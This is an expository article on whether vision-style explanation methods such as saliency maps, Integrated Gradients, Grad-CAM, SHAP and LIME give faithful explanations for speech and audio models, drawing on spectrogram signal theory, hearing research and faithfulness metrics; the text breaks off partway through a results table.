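# Interpretability for Speech and Audio Models: Do Explanations Borrowed from Vision Hold for Sound?

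## How audio models receive sound and what it means to explain them

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In audio, it covers systems that recognise speech, classify music and other sounds, detect faked voices, or hold spoken conversations. Researchers developed most of its standard tools for images, where the usual explanation is a heat map over a photograph that highlights the areas that affected the output. Audio researchers place the same heat maps over a spectrogram, which records a sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment and is usually drawn as an image. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), studies of audio models take these methods from computer vision and mostly judge the results by eye.

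Suppose a bank uses a voice agent, a system that converses in speech and can take actions. The agent has moved a caller's money, and a heat map of the call highlights the half-second in which the caller said "yes". An auditor deciding whether the agent is fit for use could take the map as evidence that the agent acted on the caller's consent. Whether the model relied on that half-second, and whether the auditor would be right to trust the map, depends partly on what the model received, which was a representation of sound rather than a picture.

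### From waveform to spectrogram

A digital recording is a waveform: a list of air-pressure measurements taken at fixed intervals, commonly 16,000 a second (16 kHz) for speech. One measurement on its own says nothing about pitch or vowels. The short-time Fourier transform gets at those by cutting the list into short overlapping windows and measuring how strongly each window oscillates at each of a set of frequencies:

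$$X[m,k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n+mH]\,w[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here $x$ is the waveform, $m$ is the window index, $k$ is the frequency index, $N$ is the window's length in samples, $H$ is the step from one window to the next, and $w$ is a taper that fades out the window's edges.

Each $X[m,k]$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of that frequency component and whose phase gives its position in its cycle. A magnitude spectrogram discards the phase, which can lose audible information. For example, within a single window, a sharp click and a burst of hiss can have the same magnitudes and differ only in phase. Turning a magnitude spectrogram back into sound therefore requires supplying a phase. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) uses the phase of the original recording.

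Most models receive a log-mel spectrogram, which compresses the sound further. The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as listeners judge pitch, and a common formula for it is $2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$, with $f$ in hertz. Software pools the frequencies into bands of equal width on this scale, so in hertz the bands are narrower at low frequencies and wider at high ones. If 80 bands cover 0 to 8,000 Hz, half of them lie below about 1,770 Hz. Taking the logarithm of each band's energy then shrinks the range between quiet and loud sounds, so that every tenfold rise in energy becomes an equal step. Pooling discards detail, so it cannot be inverted exactly.

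One second of sound at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples. With 25 ms windows ($N=400$) and 10 ms steps ($H=160$), it gives $\lfloor(16{,}000-400)/160\rfloor+1=98$ full windows, or frames. Each frame has $400/2+1=201$ distinct frequencies, 40 Hz apart, so the result is a table of 98 by 201, or 19,698 cells. Mel pooling reduces this to 98 by 80, or 7,840. Neighbouring frames share 15 of their 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring cells repeat much of the same information. The table looks like a photograph, but sounds overlap in it in a way that solid objects do not. One sound can make another inaudible to a listener (auditory masking), and listeners have to sort the mixture into sources (auditory scene analysis).

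### The models

Spectrogram classifiers are the audio models most similar to image models. *Beyond saliency* (2025), a study of emotion recognition in speech, represents the log-mel input as a height-by-width-by-1 array, with one channel where a colour photograph has three. CNN14, the classifier that Paissan and colleagues explained, has 12 two-dimensional convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the spectrogram. Their version sorts clips into 50 kinds of environmental sound. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer instead cuts the spectrogram into patches and uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to relate them to one another.

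Two widely used speech encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, take the raw waveform as input instead of a spectrogram. A block of convolutional layers turns the waveform into one vector every 20 ms, and a transformer processes those vectors. Their developers trained them on unlabelled speech by hiding stretches of it and having the network predict what belonged there. It isn't obvious where to draw a heat map for such a model. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tried scoring the waveform, the spectrogram and the vectors leaving the convolutional block. To score the spectrogram, they had to add an inverse Fourier transform before wav2vec 2.0, so the resulting map covers a representation that the unmodified model never receives.

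Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, takes a log-mel spectrogram, and its first versions used the same window, step and 80 bands as the example above. An audio-language model is a language model that takes in sound as well as text. The sound enters either through an audio encoder or as audio tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary of short sound fragments.

Developers build voice agents either as a chain of models or as a single speech-to-speech model. In a chain, a transcriber turns speech into text, a language model selects a reply or action, and a synthesiser turns the reply into speech. The difference matters a lot to the auditor at the bank. The language model in a chain receives only words, so a heat map over the transcriber's input could show why "yes" appears in the transcript, but not why the agent moved the money. In a speech-to-speech model, the caller's hesitation or a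 voice from a television in the room could affect the action directly.

### How attribution methods compute their scores

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributes to a model's output. A saliency map shows those scores over the input, here usually a spectrogram. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one answer, such as "dog bark", and $x_i$ is one cell of the spectrogram.

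The oldest method in common use is gradient saliency, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). Near any given input, a network behaves approximately like a weighted sum of the input cells, where the weight on each cell is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$. The absolute value of that derivative is the cell's score, which measures how much the output would change if the cell changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass computes the whole map. The method fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives $x$ a score of zero, even though nothing else could have raised the output.

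Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for "nothing there", to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along half the path and 0 along the rest, so $x$ receives $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the full change in output. In general the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. But the individual scores depend on the baseline, which the user picks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit equally, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to $x_2$. Image researchers often use a black picture as the baseline. For sound, Shen and colleagues used silence, converted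 into whichever representation they were scoring. Filling a log-mel table with zeros wouldn't represent silence, because a log value of 0 means an energy of one unit, so the recording would be compared with a steady noise.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 in the image networks the paper describes, and software stretches it to cover the input. If an audio network halves both axes of the 98-by-80 table four times, its final grid has about 6 by 5 cells, each spanning about 160 ms and 16 mel bands. Cells that large cannot separate most speech sounds from their neighbours, however smooth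 the stretched map looks. Transformer models use the same approach. *XSQ-AST* (2026), a system for locating flaws in synthetic speech, adapts Grad-CAM to patches and interpolates the scores up to the size of the mel input.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and distributes it back through the network one layer at a time. The method divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its activation. If a neuron has 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. An input whose contribution opposes the neuron's total receives relevance of the opposite sign. The sum stays constant from layer to layer, but Bach and colleagues point out that this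 constraint alone neither determines a unique answer nor guarantees a meaningful one.

SHAP takes its rule for sharing credit from game theory. Imagine revealing the parts of the input to the model one at a time and noting how far each moves the output when it arrives. The Shapley value of a part is its average effect over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

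where $N$ is the set of all $d$ parts and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only these values satisfy a short list of reasonable demands on scores that add up. With 7,840 cells there are $2^{7840}$ subsets, so practical versions group cells and sample; Kernel SHAP estimates the values by a weighted regression. It also assumes that the parts vary independently, which overlapping frames do not. Even exact calculations can disagree across methods. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ alone, whereas the Shapley calculation gives each input half.

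LIME approximates the model near one input with a simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into chunks, switch off random sets of them, and record the model's output each time. They then fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples closer to the original. Each chunk's score is its coefficient in the linear model. For photographs, the chunks are patches of similar pixels. Sound has no agreed equivalent. Among the adaptations that Paissan and colleagues list, SLIME uses predefined blocks of time and frequency, and audioLIME uses sources extracted from the recording, such as a singer or a drum kit. LIME can only score the chunks the researcher chose.

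Occlusion is the easiest method to picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square hid a pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". *Beyond saliency* applies the same method to patches of a spectrogram. Choosing what to put in place of a hidden patch is harder for sound, and *Listening with Attention* (2026) warns that crude removal can break the continuity of speech.

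All seven methods assign scores to parts of an input. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, argues that highlighted regions show where a model is sensitive but not what evidence it found there. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) says that most audio explanations do not show what the hidden units encode.

Feature visualization finds or synthesises inputs that strongly excite a chosen unit, to learn what the unit responds to. Searching real examples is simple but ambiguous. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) observe that if a picture of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the unit could be responding to either the bird or the branch. Synthesis starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the input to increase $a(x) - R(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the unit's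 activation and $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural. Without the penalty, the search often produces high-frequency patterns that no person recognises, such as one that the paper's example network labels "bell pepper". To use this method on audio, a researcher has to decide what a natural sound is before defining $R(x)$.

### Faithful, plausible, reliable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. Attached to a classifier, the generator produces persuasive reasons for each decision, but nothing ties those reasons to the classifier's computation. Reliability, a separate property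 that Shen and colleagues take from psychometrics, is whether a method gives the same answer when the measurement is repeated under similar conditions. A reliable method can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

The best-known warning that plausible heat maps can mislead comes from work on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew maps for trained image classifiers, then replaced the networks' weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drew the maps again. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Any map that reflects what a model learned should change under both treatments. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that drops negative values during the backward pass,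 failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the picture after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost at once. Someone who only looked at the picture would have missed this change.

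Paissan and colleagues cite these checks as showing that gradient-based methods in general behave like edge detection. That claim is broader than the result, since the plain gradient passed. Researchers also dispute how much the checks prove. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs one only as a complementary diagnostic and cites published criticism of it. Passing doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still mark the wrong sounds.

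It would be hard to tell on a spectrogram that an explanation method was only tracing edges. A vowel often appears as a stack of stripes and the burst of a "t" as a vertical line, so an edge filter would mark much of what a phonetician would point to.

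## What hearing research and signal theory say about reading spectrograms as pictures

Someone reading a saliency map on a photograph can usually name what is under the highlighted patch, such as a face or a ball. This approach works badly on a spectrogram. The survey *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham et al., 2026) has a section titled "Spectrograms are not pictures", and hearing research gives further reasons for the warning. Some differences between spectrograms and photographs cause problems for methods designed for photographs, while others mislead the person reading the map even when the scores are right.

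### Two axes that mean different things

Moving an object within a photograph doesn't change what it is. Moving a pattern sideways on a spectrogram gives the same sound at another time, but as McLoughlin and colleagues point out, moving it far up or down can turn it into a different sound. For example, a voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has its energy in harmonics, components at whole-number multiples of the pitch: 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. Sliding these stripes up by 100 Hz puts them at 300, 500 and 700 Hz. The pattern looks the same, but the frequencies are no longer multiples of their spacing, so the result isn't the same voice at a higher pitch. A voice at 300 Hz has stripes further apart, at 300, 600 and 900 Hz. A change of pitch slides the pattern without stretching it only on a logarithmic frequency axis, and the mel scale is only partly logarithmic.

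McLoughlin and colleagues make similar points about size and texture. Enlarging a dog in a photograph makes it look closer, whereas enlarging a pattern on a spectrogram makes the sound last longer and cover a wider range of frequencies. Two similar green patches at opposite corners of a photograph may both be grass, but similar textures at 0–50 Hz and at 16–18 kHz are probably unrelated.

Grad-CAM treats a spectrogram's time and frequency axes alike, so its maps are easy to misread. On an 80-band mel spectrogram, coarse cells 16 bands tall all look the same size, but one at the bottom covers about 460 Hz and one at the top covers about 3,400 Hz.

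Most objects in a photograph also occupy one connected region, but a voice appears in a spectrogram as separate stripes, one for each harmonic. A 200 Hz voice has 39 harmonics below 8,000 Hz, with other sounds in the gaps between them. A rectangular patch, the usual unit for occlusion and often for LIME, therefore covers part of the voice and whatever lies between its harmonics. The harmonics also repeat much of the same information. Listeners can often hear a pitch of 100 Hz in a sound that contains only 200, 300 and 400 Hz, an effect called the missing fundamental. If a model infers pitch in a similar way, hiding any one stripe will barely change its output, and an occlusion map will give every stripe a low score even though the stripes together determined the output.

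Listeners hear the missing fundamental less reliably than textbooks suggest. In *When Being Wrong Is Right*, Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 20 online listeners whether a sound kept its pitch after its fundamental was removed, and only 55% said yes. The change in tone quality may have led some of them to say no.

The picture also depends on the length of the analysis window. A window can separate frequencies that differ by about one divided by its length, which is 40 Hz for a 25 ms window and 200 Hz for a 5 ms window. The taper blurs both somewhat further. For a vowel spoken at 120 Hz, the long window shows one horizontal stripe per harmonic. The short window merges the harmonics but can separate the pulses of the vocal folds, so with small enough steps the same vowel appears as vertical lines about 8 ms apart. No window gives fine detail in both time and frequency. When 25 ms windows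 start every 10 ms, the 5 ms burst of a "t" spreads over two or three columns, and a heat map cannot locate it more precisely than that, even if the map's edges look sharp.

### Sounds add instead of hiding one another

In a photograph, a nearby object covers whatever is behind it, so most pixels show a single thing. Sound waves add together. Suppose the caller's "yes" overlaps with a voice from a television, and in one cell of the spectrogram the caller's component has size 1.0 and the television's has size 0.8. The cell's magnitude depends on $\varphi$, the phase difference between them:

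$$\left|1.0+0.8\,e^{i\varphi}\right|=\sqrt{1.64+1.6\cos\varphi}$$

When two voices contribute magnitudes of 1 and 0.8 to the same spectrogram cell, the cell's magnitude is 1.8 if they are in step and 0.2 if they are half a cycle apart. The energy differs by a factor of 81, or about 19 decibels, although neither voice has become louder or quieter. The cell therefore can't be attributed to either voice alone, and it can be dark even when both voices are strong.

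This limits what a time-frequency mask can do, because such masks usually only turn cells down. In the 0.2 case, silencing the television would make the cell brighter, so a mask would have to multiply the cell by five to recover the caller's component.

Using a Shapley calculation to divide credit for the cell's magnitude between the two voices doesn't solve the problem either. When the voices are in step, the caller gets 1.0 and the television 0.8. When they are half a cycle apart, adding the television to silence raises the magnitude by 0.8, and adding it to the caller's voice lowers the magnitude by 0.8. These changes average to zero, so the television gets no credit and the caller gets 0.2.

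The effect is serious only where sources are about equally strong. If two components have magnitudes of 1.0 and 0.1, the cell's magnitude stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so attributing the cell to the louder source causes little error. A map of one person speaking in a quiet room is therefore much safer to read than a map of two people talking at once.

### Bright cells that nobody hears

The inner ear works roughly like a bank of overlapping filters, each responding to a limited range of frequencies called a critical band. Harvey Fletcher measured these bands by playing a tone centred in bands of noise of various widths. Widening the noise made the tone harder to hear, but only up to a certain width. The model that grew out of this work, described in *Mechanisms of auditory masking in marine mammals*, assumes that only energy inside the filter centred on a sound can mask it.

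A standard formula for the filter's width in hertz, which *Treatment Tone Spacing and Acute Effects of Acoustic Coordinated Reset Stimulation* uses to choose tones for tinnitus patients, is

$$\mathrm{ERB}(f)=24.7\,(0.00437f+1)$$

where $f$ is the centre frequency. The width is about 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz and 456 Hz at 4,000 Hz. In an 80-band mel table, the bands at those frequencies are about 54 and 148 Hz apart, so two or three rows of the table share one auditory filter. Sounds that occupy separate rows can therefore compete inside a single filter in the ear.

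In simultaneous masking, one sound hides another that is present at the same time. A strong tone at 1,000 Hz can make a weaker one at 1,100 Hz inaudible, though a spectrogram may show both. The ear's filters have sloping edges, and loud sounds mask higher frequencies more than lower ones. In temporal masking, a loud sound can hide quieter sounds for roughly 100 ms after it ends and for about 20 ms before it starts. In a spectrogram with 10 ms steps, that is about ten columns after the sound and two before it. MP3 encoders use masking to store the hidden parts less precisely, so two files can sound alike but have different spectrograms.

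A sound must also exceed the hearing threshold, which is much higher for very low frequencies than for the middle of the range. Bao and colleagues tested several sounds that are present in the signal but hard to hear. When they played very low tones, 90% of listeners counted no sounds, and 95% counted none for strongly attenuated sounds. Most listeners (90%) did not notice a silent gap of a few milliseconds. The most relevant case for heat maps is noise with a broad ridge of energy that moves up or down in frequency. The ridge is visible as a slope on the spectrogram, but 80% of listeners described the sound simply as noise.

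Each listener judged only one example of each kind, at home and through their own headphones. Whether a sound exceeds the hearing threshold depends on playback volume, which an ordinary audio file does not specify, so the spectrogram alone cannot show whether the sound was audible. Brightness also depends partly on software settings. McLoughlin and colleagues note that the audio editor Audacity draws everything above −20 dB in white, and that other programs have different default colour scales.

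A faint cell in a spectrogram may still contain what people hear. In a recording of quiet speech over a strong 50 Hz hum, the hum can be the brightest stripe even though listeners follow the words.

Models can use sounds that people cannot hear, and attackers exploit this with changes too subtle for listeners to notice. A saliency map that highlights an inaudible sound may therefore still be faithful to the model. But an auditor who plays the highlighted half-second and hears only "yes" may attribute to that word an effect that came from something else in the same spectrogram cells.

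### How listeners sort a mixture

The psychologist Albert Bregman named auditory scene analysis. *Predictability effects in auditory scene analysis* explains that listeners have to infer the likely sources from signals that physically overlap. *Computational Models of Auditory Scene Analysis* summarises Bregman's account, in which listeners first group the incoming sound by several rules of thumb in parallel. The resulting groupings then compete, and the listener perceives the winning one.

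One of these rules, harmonicity, is that components at multiples of a common pitch tend to belong together. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, tested how much harmonicity helps people follow one talker. They resynthesised speech in three versions: normal harmonic speech, inharmonic speech with components that were not multiples of a common pitch, and whispers. With one person talking, listeners recognised words about equally well in all three. With a second talker present, they did somewhat worse on inharmonic speech and much worse on whispers. The exact spacing of the stripes in a spectrogram, which is hard to judge by eye, therefore matters mainly when voices are mixed.

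Common onset is another strong cue. *Auditory scene analysis in music* gives the example of a piano note. The hammer's knock and the string's vibration look quite different on a spectrogram, but they start within a few tens of milliseconds of each other, so people hear one event. A map that highlighted only the knock would seem to show a separate sound.

Listeners also assume that sounds continue behind interruptions. In phonemic restoration, an experimenter replaces a speech sound in a word with a cough or a burst of noise, and people hear the word as complete. If the gap is silent, they notice it. *Illusory sound texture reveals multi-second statistical completion in auditory scene analysis* reports a similar effect outside speech, in which listeners heard sound textures continue through two seconds of white noise, although the spectrogram of those two seconds shows only the noise. If a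 map for a speech recogniser highlights the noise in a restored word, a listener may think it marks the missing consonant, while someone looking at the spectrogram may think it marks only noise.

Conversely, a sound can show very little on a spectrogram and still be understood as speech. Sine-wave speech replaces natural speech with a few pure tones of changing frequency, which appear on a spectrogram as a handful of thin curves. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people can still understand it, although it lacks the spectral features that speech models usually rely on. The stacks of harmonics that a phonetician would point to in ordinary speech are evidently not necessary for understanding speech.

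### Listening experiments on machines

All of this describes people, and a network could process sound quite differently. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) tested this by running classic listening experiments on four speech recognisers. One was wav2vec 2.0, and the other three (DeepSpeech, Silero and fairseq-S2T) take inputs based on spectrograms. All four got roughly 80% of words right on undistorted recordings. The researchers then distorted the speech in several ways, varied the strength of each distortion, and compared the error curves with published results for people.

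| Distortion | What it does | People | The four recognisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local reversal | Plays each short segment backwards | Understand everything with segments of 5 to 50 ms, and something beyond 100 ms | Follow the human curve closely |
| Shuffling | Scrambles the samples within each segment | Lose the speech much sooner than with reversal | Show the same decline, and fail at around 2 ms |
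| Time warping | Speeds speech up or slows it down at the same pitch | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, less well with fast speech | Show the same lopsided curve |
| Mosaic speech | Averages energy within blocks of time and frequency, like pixelation | Do better than with reversed speech | Show the same advantage |
| Speech-noise chimeras | Combine the slow loudness changes of one sound with the fast detail of another | Are sensitive to the number of frequency bands | Show a similar sensitivity |
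| Interruptions | Replace some segments with silence or noise | Cope well with many interruptions of 10 to 100 ms | Differ from one another; wav2vec 2.0 comes closest to people |
| Repackaging | Speeds speech up, then inserts silences | Recover when the silences make up for the lost time | Get steadily worse |

The matches are impressive, given that nobody trained these systems on distorted speech. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that the curves might match only because of where speech carries its information. Any system that uses that information will perform worse when a distortion destroys it, however the system works internally. The researchers also compared the curves qualitatively, by looking for the shape of the human curve in the models' results. Model metamers, synthesised sounds that nearly reproduce a model's activations, test internal similarity more directly.

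The recognisers fail most clearly on repackaging, which means adding silences to sped-up speech until it regains its original length. People find speech very hard to follow at nearly three times its normal speed, but repackaging makes it much easier to understand. Longer silences only raised the recognisers' error rate, at every setting the researchers tried. The researchers suspect that human hearing has timing mechanisms that these networks lack.

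This result also shows a limitation of Integrated Gradients. With silence as the baseline, every cell in an inserted silence equals its baseline value and so scores exactly zero. The map would therefore be blank at the inserted silences, even though they strongly affected both people and recognisers, in opposite directions.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find closer matches in some settings. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) played people and networks mixtures of one to five everyday sounds and asked whether a given sound, such as coughing, was present. Both did worse as the number of sounds grew. The best network, a version of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, was not significantly worse than people across 51 categories. But every model did worse than people on distorted single sounds, especially when filters removed part of the frequency range. Alavilli and McDermott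 infer that the models rely more on the spectrum than people do. People may get more practice with missing frequencies because they hear sounds through walls and windows.

Griffith and colleagues trained networks to report a word spoken by one talker in a mixture, given a separate sample of that talker's voice. The networks had the same trouble as people with inharmonic and whispered speech. They also sometimes reported the other talker's word, more often when both talkers were of the same sex. A voice agent that made this error would act on a "yes" from the television instead of the caller's answer.

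*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports a much wider gap between listeners and machines. Listeners got 80% of key words right when noise was as loud as the speech, while a recogniser had error rates above 80% in heavy noise. But the study used nine volunteers and a single recogniser, so it is weak evidence about models in general. Griffith and colleagues' networks, trained on mixtures, came close to human performance across many kinds of noise.

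It is harder to tell whether audio-language models hear as people do. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) tested ten of them on ten illusions, including the missing fundamental and phonemic restoration. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the human answer 26% of the time on illusions that arise from acoustics or basic hearing, and 71% of the time on those that also involve knowledge of speech, music or everyday sound. Kim and colleagues suggest that learned expectations about language explain the higher figure better than human-like hearing does. Their human standard is strict, because all 20 listeners had absolute pitch and the benchmark kept only stimuli that produced the intended illusion. Rewording the questions shifted a model's score by as much as 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, more than most of the differences between models, so the benchmark cannot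 show whether a model restores a missing consonant from the sound or guesses it from the question.

### What accurate classifiers do and don't show

A good reply to these objections is that networks designed for photographs work well on spectrograms. Researchers kept using image networks for sound, often successfully, after *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) concluded that two-dimensional convolutional networks could not treat spectrograms with a linear frequency axis as they treat images. VGGish, a convolutional network adapted from an image classifier, was among the closest to human performance in Alavilli and McDermott's tests. Some researchers start from networks trained on photographs. *Data-Efficient Classification of Birdcall Through Convolutional Neural Networks Transfer Learning* (2019) describes shrinking birdcall spectrograms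 from 513 rows to 256 to suit such networks, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer also started with weights learned from photographs.

This success shows that spectrograms contain enough information for the task, and that a network can learn to use it without any built-in knowledge of sound. A filter that detects stripes in photographs can also detect harmonics, and later layers can learn that a stripe's height matters. *Explaining Spectrograms in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests that networks often treat spectrograms as ordinary images and miss the significance of the frequency axis. Alavilli and McDermott's filtering results suggest otherwise, at least for their models, which relied on frequency content more than people did.

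A network's accuracy reveals little about which evidence it used. *Music Classification* (2021) notes that networks designed around harmonics performed about as well as ordinary convolutional networks, which had been criticised for ignoring harmonic relationships. This is a fair defence of ordinary networks as classifiers, but it is a problem for explanations, because two networks can reach the same score while combining frequencies differently, and an explanation map that correctly describes one may be wrong about the other.

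The differences between spectrograms and photographs don't prove that heat maps are unfaithful. A gradient is a correct derivative whether the input came from a camera or a microphone. Habits from working with images enter when someone chooses rectangular patches, stretches a coarse grid over both axes or picks a baseline, and again when someone looks at the result. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Listen to Interpret* that highlighted parts of a spectrogram mean less to ordinary users than highlighted parts of an image, which is plausible given how much of hearing a spectrogram leaves out. In the bank's case, the scores over the half-second of "yes" could be accurate for every cell and still not show whether the energy that mattered came from the caller or the television.

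## Tests that remove or keep the highlighted sound

One way to check a saliency map is to edit the recording and run the model again. If the map highlights the sound that determined the answer, that sound alone should produce the same answer, and the recording without it should not. Most faithfulness scores for audio use one or both of these edits. They are easy to compute because they don't require knowing in advance which sound the model should have used. But an edited recording is a new input, so the edit itself may affect the model's answer.

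### Four scores and a worked case

Let $X$ be the spectrogram of a clip and $M$ a time-frequency mask made from the saliency map, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each cell. Multiplying cell by cell gives the kept part, $M\odot X$, and the rest, $(1-M)\odot X$. Let $c$ be the class that the classifier chose for the full clip and $f(X)_c$ its score for that class. Paissan and colleagues average the following scores, among others, over $N$ clips:

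$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{\max\big(0,\;f(X_n)_c-f(M_n\odot X_n)_c\big)}{f(X_n)_c}$$

$$\text{Average Increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(M_n\odot X_n)_c>f(X_n)_c\big]$$

$$\text{Faithfulness on Spectra}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big(f(X_n)_c-f\big((1-M_n)\odot X_n\big)_c\Big)$$

$$\text{Input Fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max f(X_n)=\arg\max f(M_n\odot X_n)\big]$$

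Three metrics compare the model's output on the full clip with its output on the highlighted part alone. Average Drop is the percentage of the score lost, so lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of clips whose score goes up, and Input Fidelity is the percentage that keep their predicted class. Faithfulness on Spectra measures how far the score falls when the highlighted part is removed instead.

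Suppose a classifier gives "dog bark" a score of 0.80 for a full clip, 0.60 for the highlighted part and 0.30 for the rest. The drop is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.80, or 25%. The clip adds nothing to Average Increase, and its Faithfulness on Spectra is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If the scores are probabilities that sum to one, the clip passes Input Fidelity, because 0.60 leaves at most 0.40 for any other class. However, "dog bark" could also be the top answer for the rest of the clip, since 0.30 can easily be the highest score when 49 other classes share the remaining 0.70. In that case, the highlighted sound would be enough to produce the answer but not necessary for it.

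In *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) define these properties separately. A sufficient signal is a smallest set of frequencies that produces the original class by itself. A complete signal also produces the original class by itself, and filtering it out of the recording changes the class. They expect recordings to contain several sufficient signals more often than just one.

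Words can be redundant in the same way as harmonics. If the bank's caller says "yes, that's right", either phrase might be enough for the voice agent to move the money, so a test that removes one phrase at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Removing combinations of phrases, as SHAP does, avoids this error but requires running the model many more times.

A map can also get perfect scores on several measures by highlighting the whole recording. Such a map has an Average Drop of 0 and an Input Fidelity of 1, and it gets full credit for deletion because nothing is left. These scores therefore mean little unless the researcher also reports how much of the recording each map kept. Average Increase does not reward such a map, since the classifier's score cannot rise on an unchanged clip. However, a good noise filter could raise the score on many noisy clips without using any information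 about the classifier.

### L-MAC, a method trained to pass

Paissan and colleagues' own method, L-MAC (short for the title of their paper), trains a second network, called a decoder, to produce the time-frequency mask. The decoder reads the classifier's four deepest internal representations, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Its training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{in}}L\big(f(M_\theta\odot X),y\big)-\lambda_{\text{out}}L\big(f((1-M_\theta)\odot X),y\big)+R(M_\theta)$$

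where $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights, $y$ is the classifier's own answer (right or wrong), and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the score for $y$. For the dog-bark clip, the first loss is $-\ln 0.60=0.51$ and the second is $-\ln 0.30=1.20$. Training pushes the first down and the second up, so the kept part should support the answer and the rest should not. Highlighting everything would go a long way towards satisfying both, so $R$ includes a penalty on the mask's size.

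The decoder applies its mask to the ordinary spectrogram rather than the mel version. Software then converts the masked spectrogram to mel bands for the classifier, or combines it with the original recording's phase to make playable audio. The classifier scores the mel bands, not the audio. Because neighbouring windows overlap, converting the masked spectrogram to audio and analysing it again would partly fill in the masked regions. Listeners therefore hear something close, but not identical, to what the classifier scored.

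The main experiment used ESC-50, a collection of environmental recordings in 50 classes, with background noise added. The classifier correctly labeled 78% of the clips in one held-out part of the collection and 75% in the other. The table gives results for edits to the ordinary spectrogram.

| Method | Average Increase (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) | Faithfulness on Spectra (higher is better) | Input Fidelity (higher is better) |
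| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient saliency | 0.00 | 15.79 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.00 | 15.79 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 15.45 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
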